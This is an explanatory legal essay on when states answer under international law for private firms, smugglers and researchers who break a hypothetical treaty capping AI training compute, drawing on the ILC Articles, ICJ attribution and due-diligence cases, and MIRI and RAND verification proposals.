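# State responsibility for AI treaty violations by private firms, smugglers and researchers abroad

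## What it means for a private actor to break an AI treaty

State responsibility is the branch of international law that determines when a state must answer for a breach of its obligations. The hard cases mostly involve people and firms outside any government, known as private actors, such as a dealer who sells centrifuge parts, a shipping company that carries forbidden oil, or a hacker who may or may not take orders from an intelligence service. An AI agreement, meaning a binding agreement between states that limits AI development or the chips it needs, would raise similar cases because companies do most of the work it would limit. No such agreement had appeared in public reporting by early December 2026, so claims about responsibility under one rest on draft texts and precedents from other fields.

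### A hypothetical breach

Suppose that three states, A, B and C, have joined an AI agreement that caps the size of training runs, the long computations that set a model's parameters. A company headquartered in A trains a model far above the cap. It does so in a leased warehouse in B, using chips smuggled into the country and engineers who are citizens of C. When the model is discovered, all three governments deny having known about it. A's government says the company hid its foreign operation from regulators, B's says nobody told it the chips were there, and C's says its citizens are free to work where they choose. A is called the home state of the company, C the home state of the engineers, and B the territorial state.

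Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the race towards AI far more capable than people, wrote a model treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The MIRI draft agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that make up the computation. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. For further training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10^23 FLOP.

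The draft would also bar anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, and 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limit supports the training rule because 16 chips running continuously at the H100's rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

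Scher and colleagues describe these figures as best guesses that would need further study. The figures are also low enough that a company could break the ban with a model well behind the best of its day. On the estimates Scher and colleagues use, two 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

Suppose the company in the example uses 2,000 smuggled H100-equivalents for a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the permitted maximum. If the chips operate at 40 per cent of their rated speed, the run takes about six weeks. At the 2025 price the chips would cost a little over $60 million, and smugglers would presumably charge more. Many private firms can raise that much, so the scale of the run would be poor evidence that a government was behind it.

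### Five questions in one accusation

The claim that "A broke the treaty" combines answers to five questions, each with its own evidence and law.

The run exceeded the cap and the cluster was outside any monitored facility, so the event that the agreement exists to stop has happened. The company cannot have broken the agreement, because it never joined. Only A, B and C made promises, and whether one of them broke its promise depends on what it promised. A government that promised only not to train such models itself has kept its promise if a private firm trained one, but a government that promised not to let others train them may have broken its promise. The MIRI draft agreement takes this wider form, covering "any entity within its jurisdiction". If B had not joined the agreement, it would owe the others nothing under it, and they could bring a complaint only against A and C.

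Who did it? This is a question of fact about the engineers, the company, the smugglers and whoever paid them.

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility (the ILC Articles), the standard reference, a private actor's conduct legally counts as a state's own only on limited grounds, such as the state's direction or control. An investigator could know everything about a company that did what an AI treaty prohibits and still be unable to say whether a ministry gave the order.

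A state may be responsible for failing to prevent the run even if it had no part in it. Many treaties impose a duty to prevent, which requires states to use reasonable means to stop private actors from causing a prohibited result. A government that did not know about the run can still breach this duty if it had the means to find out and did not use them. In the example, B looks most exposed because the warehouse, its power supply and the customs post were all within its reach. A's position depends on how closely it had to watch its companies abroad, and C's on whether it had any duty to supervise citizens who had emigrated.

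What other states may do depends on the answers to the other four questions. A state with jurisdiction over the company can prosecute it, seize its assets or impose sanctions on it. A state wronged by a government may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the responsible state comply. If it targets the wrong government, it commits a breach itself. The stakes would be higher under the MIRI draft agreement, because Scher and colleagues envisage that members could go beyond diplomacy and economic sanctions to disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

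The three denials also have different implications. A's denial, if true, rules out the charge that A directed the company, but leaves open whether A should have known what the company was doing. B's denial is close to an admission that nobody was checking. C hardly denies the facts, and in effect claims that it had no duty.

### Three meanings of attribution

Lawyers, intelligence analysts and journalists use the word "attribution" in different senses. Factual attribution means finding out who carried out an act. Legal attribution means treating the act as a state's own under international law. Public attribution is a government's public statement that another state is behind the act.

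Factual attribution can happen in stages. Investigators might identify the engineers from payroll records within a day, but they could take a year to find the beneficial owner of the shell company that leased the warehouse, and they might never identify the official who promised that owner protection. A claim to have "attributed" the run can honestly refer to any of these stages, so it matters how far up the chain the evidence goes.

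Legal attribution applies a rule to the facts. Two lawyers who agree on every fact can still disagree about attribution, for instance over whether a state loan, a board seat and a habit of informal consultation add up to control. If a state's ministry ordered a training run, the run was that state's act from the start, even if nobody outside the ministry ever learns of it.

Public attribution is a political decision. An intelligence agency may be certain of A's role but advise silence because a statement would expose a source. A government may also name A on thinner evidence to rally allies, without claiming that the legal tests are met. Outsiders usually see only the statement and have to infer how much evidence and legal analysis supports it. In the hypothetical case, the statements that "a company from A" trained the model and that "A" trained it might appear in the same news report, although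 the second is a far larger claim.

### Treaties bind states, and companies build the models

A treaty binds the states that join it, and it binds a company only through national law, when a member state implements it with statutes, licences and inspections. Implementation can fail because the parliament never passes the statute, the statute does not cover subsidiaries abroad, or the regulator has no staff to enforce it.

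This chain matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, because governments ran the weapons programmes that arms control treaties limited. Scher and colleagues expect that under present conditions a private company would build the first superintelligence, perhaps in partnership with government agencies, and they think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist today. Both are judgements about a secretive field, but if the second is right, an early breach is more likely to come from an ordinary commercial project than from a secret state one.

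That possibility of partnership makes denial plausible. A company that sells to the defence ministry, borrows from a state bank and hires former officials has ordinary business ties to its government, and those ties would exist whether or not the government knew about a warehouse in B.

### What verification studies leave open

Researchers have written a good deal about how to detect a breach of an AI agreement and much less about how to tell whose breach it was. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, imagine the major AI projects of the future as "state-involved efforts". They take the main threat to be well-resourced governments, which may spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and billions more on defeating the inspectors. This makes engineering sense, since a safeguard that withstands an intelligence service should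 withstand a smuggler too, but it means they assume the state's involvement. They also leave out enforcement, where the distinction between a firm and its government would matter most.

Some of the tools Scher and Thiergart describe would still help establish the facts. A registry of chip owners and locations would show who last held the smuggled chips lawfully. Chips that prove their position by exchanging timed signals with servers around the world would indicate that they are in B. But Scher and Thiergart also observe that the case for gathering chips in a few places concerns where the chips are, rather than who owns or uses them. A customer in A can rent machines in B, so a confirmed location identifies the territorial state but not the customer. Distributed training, in which several sites share one run, could also involve more than one territorial state.

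Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not gone through peer review, also aim for methods that work against states determined to hide a violation. They break verification into four tasks:

- confirm that declared models and their outputs came about as claimed;
- confirm that declared models, data and code have the required properties;
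- account for all use of known AI data centres;
- confirm that no actor has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that it could use for a violation.

The company in the example would count as a failure of the last task, because "no actor" includes private ones. None of the four tasks establishes whether the actor was working for a government. Baker and colleagues also concentrate on larger uses, involving thousands of chips over multiple months, while the company needs only 2,000 chips for six weeks.

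Of the methods Baker and colleagues describe, those that rely on people come closest to showing whether a state was behind a violation. A whistleblower, an interview or an intercepted call could reveal an order from a ministry, while a power meter could not. They rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Dozens of engineers may know about an illegal training run, but perhaps only three people know that an official approved it.

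The MIRI draft agreement has the same tilt. Scher and colleagues think a private company is the most likely builder, but when they discuss how the agreement might fail, they single out countries outside it and covert state-backed projects inside it. They could fairly reply that a dangerous model is equally dangerous whoever trains it, and that the urgent task is to stop the run. That holds for the first days, but even then the way to stop the run depends on whether B's government is involved. If the government is innocent, its police can close the warehouse that afternoon, but if it is complicit, a request to its police warns the people inside.

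### No binding limits as of December 2026

The nearest thing to a general AI treaty is the convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened for signature in September 2024. The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have all signed. According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, and by September 2026 only the EU had deposited one. Signatories must already refrain from acts that would defeat the convention's purpose, which is to keep AI compatible with rights and democratic institutions, but it does not cap training or chips.

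Talks on autonomous weapons have produced no binding limits either. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to keep working on a possible accord for two more years. A proposal by seven countries to open negotiations on actual rules failed.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. States can bind themselves orally, but it would be hard to hold anyone to an understanding that the public knows from one side's television interview. The understanding also concerns military decisions rather than the training of models. The Straits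 Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi's earlier meetings in 2026 led to an agreement to improve communication on AI risks. Trump has meanwhile declared that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

Other efforts are still proposals. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked member states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The British government hopes for a "pact" at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, though its form is unsettled, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, by the international lawyers Koh and Walton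 (2026), calls for urgent legal work on the subject.

The commitments with deadlines come from companies. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September 2026, and have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and convene independent board committees by 31 January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. These are promises by firms to one government, so if a signatory ignored them, no other state could claim that the United States had broken an obligation towards it.

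The chip diversion cases of 2025 and 2026 also fall outside treaty law. They are breaches of national export law, chiefly that of the United States, which one government writes, enforces and can change at will. On 16 November 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including through rented computing power in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A smuggler who evades such rules can go to prison under American law. Unlike state B in the example, the country where the chips end up has not promised under any AI treaty to keep them out.

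## When a private firm's conduct counts as the state's own

Lawyers would start by presuming that the company from A acted for itself when it trained the forbidden model in B. In the commentary on its Articles, the International Law Commission notes that international law does not treat everything a state's citizens and companies do as the state's own conduct, though in theory it could. This is partly to limit responsibility to what the state does as an organisation and partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. The company's registration and headquarters in A therefore do not make the training run A's act.

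The ILC Articles list the only exceptions, so a state is not responsible for private conduct outside the list unless it has given some special undertaking. The International Law Commission (2001) drew up the Articles largely from court decisions and state practice, and the UN General Assembly took note of them that December. The Articles are not a treaty, but lawyers generally regard most of them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed anything.

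### Government bodies and their equivalents

Under Article 4, anything a state organ does in its official capacity is an act of the state. Organs include ministries, courts, parliaments, police forces and armies, as well as provincial and local governments. In 1999, when Arizona was about to execute Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, told the United States that its international undertakings also bound the governor of Arizona. If a Chinese city or an American state carried out a forbidden training run in its own computing centre, the country would be responsible, even if national law gave the national government no power to stop the run. A ministry's official acts count even when their purpose is commercial, such as renting out chips for profit.

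A body that acts as a state organ counts as one under Article 4, even if the government declines to call it an organ. The ICJ also treats a private group as an organ if the group depends on the state so completely that it is merely the state's instrument. Mačák's 2016 article on cyber operations, *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission’s Articles on State Responsibility*, gives the example of a team of officials and private security specialists that a state assembles for an emergency and keeps under its complete control. Everything such a group does for the state counts as the state's act, even without proof that the state specifically ordered it. The threshold is therefore high, and a laboratory with its own investors, other customers and a record of turning work down does not meet it, even if the government is its largest client.

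### Public powers and disobeyed orders

Article 5 covers companies that are not state organs but exercise governmental authority under national law. The International Law Commission's examples include private security firms that guard prisoners and airlines with delegated immigration powers. If a railway company has police powers, its arrests count as acts of the state, but its ticket sales do not. The state need not control the company's decisions, because it has already given the company the power. The category is narrow, though, since the law must authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority, not merely permit it.

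Training a model is not a governmental function, even when the AI company doing it holds a licence. Article 5 would matter more for firms that supervise other firms. If A's parliament empowered a private auditor to approve training runs, and the auditor approved one above the cap, the approval would be A's act.

Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what an organ, or a company with public powers, does in its official capacity, even if the act exceeds its authority or defies instructions. Spain gave a practical reason for this in 1898, saying that otherwise there would usually be no way to prove whether an agent had acted on orders. In the *Caire* case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that their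 status gave them.

If a scientist at a government laboratory uses its cluster for a forbidden run, the run would probably count as the state's own act, even if it violated written orders. If the scientist spends weekends writing code for a friend's start-up, that is private conduct. If an official in B takes a bribe to approve the warehouse's power supply, the approval is still B's act.

### The meaning of control

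Article 7 does not cover ordinary private companies, so most accusations about AI firms would depend on Article 8. Under that article, private conduct counts as the state's own if the people involved are in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, when they carry it out. Three cases have shaped the meaning of control.

In the early 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua sued, arguing that the United States controlled the contras so closely that all their conduct, including abuses against civilians, counted as its own. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in its 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (known as *Nicaragua*). It found that heavy subsidies, and even general control over a force that depended on American support, did not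 prove that the United States had directed the abuses, because the contras could have committed them on their own. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the specific operations in which the abuses occurred.

The evidence in the case included a manual on psychological warfare that the CIA gave to one of the contra forces in 1983. The manual discouraged indiscriminate violence, but it also discussed the possible need to shoot civilians who tried to leave a town and advised the "neutralization" of local judges and officials after the semblance of a trial. A congressional committee found that senior CIA officials had either not read the manual or not known about it, and blamed negligence. The International Court of Justice held that the United States had encouraged abuses by distributing the manual, but it did not treat the abuses themselves as American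 acts.

The Court still held the United States responsible for the planning, direction and support it had provided, and in certain instances for operations in which it had taken part and given directions. A state that helps a company with a forbidden training run could likewise be responsible for the help but not for the run. Whether the help was unlawful would depend on the agreement, because Article 16, the general rule on complicity, covers only help that one state gives another.

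The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which tried individuals for war crimes, took a different approach in 1999. Some of the charges against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, applied only in wars between states, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting inside Bosnia on behalf of Yugoslavia. They held that overall control was enough. A state has overall control of an armed force if it not only finances and equips the force but also takes part in planning and supervising its military operations. It need not have controlled the particular operation in which a crime took place. The judges applied this test only to organised armed groups and kept a stricter one for individuals and loosely organised groups.

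Bosnia invoked this looser test when it sued Serbia over Srebrenica, where the Bosnian Serb army killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys in July 1995. The International Court of Justice refused to apply the test in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), known as *Bosnian Genocide*. Serbia had paid some of the army's officers and helped to supply it, but the Court found that the army was not completely dependent on Serbia. It also found no proof that Serbia had instructed the killers or had effective control of the operation. The Court therefore did not treat the genocide as Serbia's own act, but it held that Serbia had breached its separate duty to prevent it.

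The Court gave several reasons for keeping the effective control test. The ICTY tried individuals and did not need to rule on the responsibility of states. Whether a war is international and whether a state answers for a massacre are different questions, and logic does not require the same test for both. The Court also thought that the overall control test stretched the link between a state and the act too far, because a state answers only for its own conduct.

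The Court also rejected Bosnia's argument that the special nature of genocide justified a looser test. It held that the rules of attribution do not vary with the kind of wrong unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule. Under an AI agreement without such a rule, a forbidden model would be no easier to attribute to a state, however dangerous it was.

The International Law Commission wrote its commentary between the *Tadić* and *Bosnian Genocide* rulings and left the test slightly flexible, observing that control is a matter for appreciation in each case. Some lawyers have read this as allowing a looser test in new fields. Mačák is sceptical, having found little state practice to support one for cyber operations. There is even less for AI development.

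### Three routes through Article 8

Mačák argues that lawyers concentrate too much on control, because "instructions", "direction" and "control" are separate standards and any one of them is enough to attribute conduct to the state. But James Crawford, who guided the final draft for the International Law Commission, generally treated direction and control as a single test, and Antonio Cassese, one of the judges in *Tadić*, grouped instructions with direction.

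Mačák's best evidence is the drafting history. A 1974 draft covered only people acting "on behalf of" a state. In 1998 Crawford proposed adding conduct under a state's "direction and control", and the drafting committee changed "and" to "or" because it did not want to require both. That is good evidence that either one is sufficient, but weaker evidence of what "direction" means by itself, and the Commission's commentary mostly discusses the two together.

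In Mačák's account, a state gives instructions when it decides on an act and tells a private actor to carry it out. A single order can be enough, such as a ministry's contract with the company in A for a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The order need not settle every detail, and a government that is deliberately vague takes the risk that its agent will read the order broadly. Shared goals and general encouragement are not enough. If A's president urged its companies to build the world's best model, whatever it took, the speech would not make the run in B an act of A.

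Direction involves a continuing relationship in which the state guides a subordinate, even if it never expressly orders the particular act. To identify direction, Mačák draws on a World Trade Organization dispute over South Korean support for a chipmaker, in which the appeal judges expected that a government directing a private body would in most cases use some form of threat or inducement. Suppose that an official from A's ministry meets the company every month, describes the capabilities the ministry expects, and mentions that the company's next loan depends on progress. No one has ordered the run in B, but A would have difficulty claiming that the company chose it freely. Few courts have addressed direction, so an accuser who relied on it would have little case law to cite.

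The ICJ kept a strict test of control, under which the state takes part in planning the operation, supports it throughout, and can determine how it starts, proceeds and ends. In the warehouse, officials might meet this test by approving the training plan, deciding when the run starts and being able to shut it down.

Which of these routes applies matters when a company exceeds its instructions. Suppose that A's ministry commissions an approved run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the company secretly continues to 3 × 10^24. According to the International Law Commission, a state that gives lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that they will be carried out unlawfully, so A would not be responsible for the extra computation if it clearly went beyond the task. But if the ministry had effective control of the run, the extra computation would still be A's act, even though the company ignored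 a particular instruction.

### Companies that the state owns

Many governments own companies that could build or host AI systems. In *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, Bekker (2023) quotes a UN definition of state-owned enterprises that covers commercial entities in which the government has a controlling interest through full, majority or significant minority ownership.

State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct the state's. The International Law Commission starts from the principle that companies are legally separate from the state, and it does not consider a company's creation by special law enough to attribute its conduct to the state. It relies on decisions of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which heard disputes that followed Iran's 1979 revolution. In one case, a state-owned oil company had in effect seized property, but the tribunal did not attribute the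 seizure to Iran because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to order it. In other cases, conduct was attributed to the state because there was evidence that the state had used its ownership or control to achieve a particular result.

International law also disregards the separation between a state and a company when the company is a mere device for fraud or evasion. If A's ministry had set up the shell company that leased the warehouse in order to hide its own project, A could not use the company's separate identity to avoid responsibility. Investigators would need to show why the company existed as well as who owned it.

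### Adopting the act afterwards

A private act can also become the state's own if the state adopts it afterwards. In November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Days earlier Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's revolutionary leader, had called on young Iranians to expand their attacks on the United States and Israel. The ICJ held in 1980 that this general call did not authorise the seizure, so the seizure was not at first Iran's own act, although Iran was already responsible for failing to protect the embassy. Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue in order to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities repeatedly endorsed this policy. The Court held that this made the continued occupation and the detention of the hostages acts of the Iranian state.

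Under Article 11, which generalises from cases of this kind, a state answers for private conduct if, and to the extent that, it acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. The International Law Commission requires more than approval, because governments often applaud an act without accepting responsibility for it. Adoption must be clear and unequivocal, but a state can show it through actions as well as words. If the adoption is unqualified, the Commission sees good reason to apply it retroactively from the start of the act.

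This rule could matter a great deal for AI because a trained model remains useful after its training run ends. Suppose A's government had no part in the run in B but, on learning of it, had its intelligence service take the model and use it. Other states could plausibly argue that A had adopted the project. A minister who merely praised the engineers' skill would not have committed A to anything. A government that kept the model and said it was only studying the risks would be harder to judge. It could protect itself by inviting the agreement's verification body to observe.

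### Four kinds of AI developer

A government laboratory is the easiest case. The institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are state bodies, so a forbidden training run at one of them would very probably be China's act under Article 4, and under Article 7 it would remain so even if the researchers had defied Beijing. The American national laboratories are harder, because the Energy Department owns them but hires contractors to operate most of them, including Los Alamos. If the department instructed the contractor to do the training run, it would be an American act under Article 8. If the contractor's staff did it in secret, the accusing state would first have to show that the laboratory is in substance a state organ or was exercising governmental authority, because Article 7 applies only to such bodies.

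China Telecom, which sells cloud computing, is largely owned by the Chinese state. The United States has no state-owned cloud firm of similar size, but in August 2025 its government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. Neither holding would be enough to make the company's conduct the state's own. If China Telecom rented 2,000 chips to someone who used them for a forbidden training run, the rental would be the company's own act unless Beijing had used its position as owner to arrange it, or the company had been exercising public powers. The same would be true if Intel sold chips to a forbidden project. If the government had arranged the deal, supplying the computing power would be its act, but the training would still be the customer's unless the customer was also acting for the government.

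In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese developer Zhipu on a trade blacklist, alleging that it had helped to modernise China's military, which Zhipu disputed. Under *Nicaragua*, money and dependence would not be enough to attribute a forbidden run by any of these companies to its government, even if every allegation were true. A contract that specified the run would be enough, because it would count as an instruction. Without such an instruction, an accuser would have to show that officials guided the work through promises or threats, or ran the project themselves. The ICTY's looser test would probably not help the accuser, since it applies to organised armed groups.

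Private laboratories with political or intelligence obligations are the hardest cases. Chinese company law requires companies to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. American law also allows compulsion. For instance, courts can order communications companies to assist with surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Firms and states can also have personal ties, as when the US Army commissioned executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir as reserve officers in June 2025.

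The Chinese Communist Party is not formally a government department, but the International Law Commission looks at practice as well as law when it identifies state organs. The Party's central bodies direct the government and would very likely qualify, so their order to a laboratory would count as China's. A committee of the laboratory's own employees has a weaker link to the state. It resembles the workers' councils in revolutionary Iran, which the Commission cites to show that the state's creation of a body is not enough to attribute the body's later conduct to the state. Similarly, an American executive with a reserve commission can act as an officer one day and for the company the next. In each case, attribution depends more on the capacity in which the person acted than on their title.

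A law that imposes a general duty to help the intelligence services does not confer public authority on everyone it covers, so Article 5 would not apply. A state also does not control a firm merely by having a power over it that it has not used. In *Nicaragua*, the United States could have cut off its aid to the contras, but the ICJ did not treat that as enough to establish control. But if an agency uses such a law to order a laboratory to carry out a run, the run is the state's act, whether or not the laboratory obeyed willingly. These laws also make it easier to give a secret order, which is a reason to investigate but not proof that anyone gave one.

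### Does the strict test reward distance?

Critics object that the effective control test lets governments benefit from private wrongdoing as long as they stay out of the details. Cassese thought the test very demanding and hard to satisfy with evidence, and Mačák reports the complaint that it makes information warfare far too easy for governments to hide. The same could happen under an AI agreement. A government that wanted a forbidden model could lend a company money, let it know that success would be welcome, and avoid discussing the training run. If the run came to light, the government could truthfully say that it had neither ordered nor controlled it.

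Defenders of the strict test reply that a looser test would make states responsible for conduct they did not choose. Mačák adds that it would make unfounded accusations easier, and that such accusations can escalate a dispute. Both points matter for AI because the American and Chinese governments support their chip and AI industries on a large scale. If financial support and regular consultation were enough, each government would be responsible for decisions its companies had made alone, perhaps in defiance of its own rules, and other states could take countermeasures against it.

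The ICTY's test would also help the critics less than they might expect. It requires the state to help plan or supervise operations, so a government that only pays a firm and hints at what it wants would fall outside it too. A test loose enough to catch that government could also attribute a breach to a conscientious regulator that had failed to detect it. An AI agreement would probably require governments to license training runs, inspect them and halt those that break the rules, and these powers look much like control.

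The strict test is therefore the better default, but it does not cover a government that funds a run and ignores what the firm does. Such a government may still have breached a duty to prevent the run. States that want a broader rule can write one into the treaty, because under Article 55 the ILC Articles give way to special rules.

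## When a state is responsible for failing to prevent a breach

A government that funds a company and ignores what it does may avoid having the company's conduct attributed to it, but the government can still be responsible for its own inaction. Iran was responsible for failing to protect the American embassy before Khomeini adopted the militants' occupation of it. The authorities who did nothing to stop the militants were organs of the state, so their inaction was Iran's own conduct.

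The same reasoning could apply to state B, where the company from A trained its forbidden model. The accusing state would have to show that B had a duty to prevent such runs and did less than the duty required, but not that B's officials ordered the run or knew the company's owners. That is easier to prove than direction or control, but it is a smaller charge, because B would be responsible for poor policing and not for training the model.

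When the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ about states' duties on climate change, some governments argued that they could not be responsible for the greenhouse gases that private companies emit. In July 2025, the Court replied in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) that states must regulate private emitters, so the conduct to examine is the state's own failure to regulate, and there is no question of attributing the companies' conduct to the state.

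### Conduct and result

An obligation of result requires a state to bring about an outcome, while an obligation of conduct requires it to make a proper effort. If an AI agreement required that no run above 10^24 FLOP take place on a member's territory, B would break it as soon as the company's run passed the limit, however hard B's police had searched. If the agreement required members to take all reasonable measures to prevent such runs, B would break it only by failing to take a reasonable measure.

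One treaty can contain both obligations of result and obligations of conduct. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each member must prepare and submit a national plan, which is an obligation of result, and must then make its best efforts to carry the plan out, which is an obligation of conduct. The ICJ added that neither kind is automatically more demanding. For example, submitting a plan is easy, but a best-efforts duty can be strict.

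Duties to prevent private wrongdoing are usually obligations of conduct. In *Bosnian Genocide* the ICJ held that a state is not required to succeed in preventing genocide, but must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide as far as possible. It also held that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. Under the same rule, lax chip inspections in B would not be a failure to prevent a forbidden run until somebody carried one out, although they might breach a separate promise to inspect.

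### Knowing what happens on one's territory

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and more than 40 sailors died. Three weeks later British minesweepers found 22 moored mines in the same channel. Britain claimed that Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance. The ICJ found in the *Corfu Channel* case (*Judgment of 9 April 1949*) that Britain had not proved this and that the minelayers remained unknown.

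The Court still held Albania responsible. It concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, since Albania was watching the strait closely and the nearest mine was only about 500 metres from the shore. Albania should therefore have warned approaching ships, and it had time to do so because its lookouts had reported the British squadron almost two hours before the first explosion. The Court based the duty to warn partly on the rule that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

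The word "knowingly" limits the rule. The Court refused to presume that a state knew, or ought to have known, about every unlawful act on its territory merely because it controls that territory. Territorial control does not shift the burden of proof either, although it lets the victim rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. But when another state asks for an explanation, a government cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. It may have to explain, up to a point, how it used the means it had to investigate.

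Under later decisions, governments have less excuse for failing to look for risks. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the duty to act began when a state learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The climate opinion requires states to seek out, within their means, the scientific information they need to judge a risk.

An illegal data centre is harder to notice than a minefield within sight of a lookout post. At full load, 2,000 H100 chips draw about 1.4 megawatts, plus cooling. Many ordinary factories use as much, so the power supply alone would not prove that B knew what was in the warehouse. If a foreign government sent B a letter giving the address, B could no longer plead ignorance and would have to explain what it did next.

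### Passing laws and enforcing them

In 2006 Argentina sued Uruguay over two pulp mills that foreign companies planned to build on the river between the two countries. The case concerned a 1975 treaty that required both states to protect the river and to consult through a joint commission. The ICJ held that due diligence, the effort that a duty to prevent requires, means that a state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for instance by monitoring what they do.

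The ICJ's press release *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) says the court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to cooperate but not its substantive duties to protect the environment. Uruguay should have informed the joint commission before issuing the first environmental permits. The court did not accept information from the mill companies as a substitute, because the treaty placed the duty on the state (ICJ 2010). The judges examined both sides' factual evidence on pollution in detail and found no breach, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law.

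If an AI agreement required governments to report large training runs, a report filed by the company would probably not fulfill the government's duty. The case also suggests that a missed report is easier to prove than weak supervision. Argentina could point to the date on a permit, but to prove its pollution claim it had to persuade the judges on contested scientific evidence.

Deep-sea mining is a closer parallel to AI licensing, because a private company may mine the seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 10,000 people, wanted to sponsor a mining company but feared liability it could not pay. Its concern led to a request for advice from the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court in Hamburg. The Chamber gave its opinion in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect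 to Activities in the Area* (2011).

The law of the sea treaty gives sponsoring states a "responsibility to ensure" that their contractors follow the rules. The Chamber read this as a duty to use adequate means and do their utmost, not to guarantee compliance. It explained that treaties use "ensure" as a middle course when it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by people under its jurisdiction, but unsatisfactory to rely only on the principle that private conduct is not attributable to the state.

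The sponsor is therefore liable only for its own failure. A claimant must prove that the failure caused the damage, because the Chamber refused to presume it. If a sponsor has taken all the necessary measures and its contractor cannot pay for the harm, the sponsor does not have to cover the shortfall. An AI agreement that copied this wording would leave similar gaps. People harmed by a forbidden model from a licensed laboratory might have no claim against the government that licensed the laboratory, if it had supervised the laboratory properly.

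### Influence and risk

The ICJ's treatment of Serbia in *Bosnian Genocide* matters most for governments with close ties to AI companies. What a state must do to prevent genocide depends heavily on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit it. That capacity depends on the state's distance from the events and its political and other links with those people, and the state may use only means that international law permits. Serbia had strong political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serb leaders, and its government knew enough about them to see the danger at Srebrenica, but it could not show that it had tried to prevent the killings.

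Serbia's support for the Bosnian Serb army was thus not enough to make the massacre Serbia's own act, but it increased what Serbia had to do to prevent one. This partly answers the complaint that the effective control test rewards governments for keeping their distance. If A lends the company money, buys its products and appoints a director, those ties may not prove that A controlled the run in B. But they give A ways to learn about the run and put pressure on the company, so a tribunal could expect more of A than of a government with no such ties.

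The Court also held that Serbia could not escape responsibility by showing that its best efforts would have failed, since the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. But the likely effect of Serbia's efforts did matter for compensation. The Court awarded Bosnia none because Bosnia had not shown with sufficient certainty that action by Serbia would have averted the genocide.

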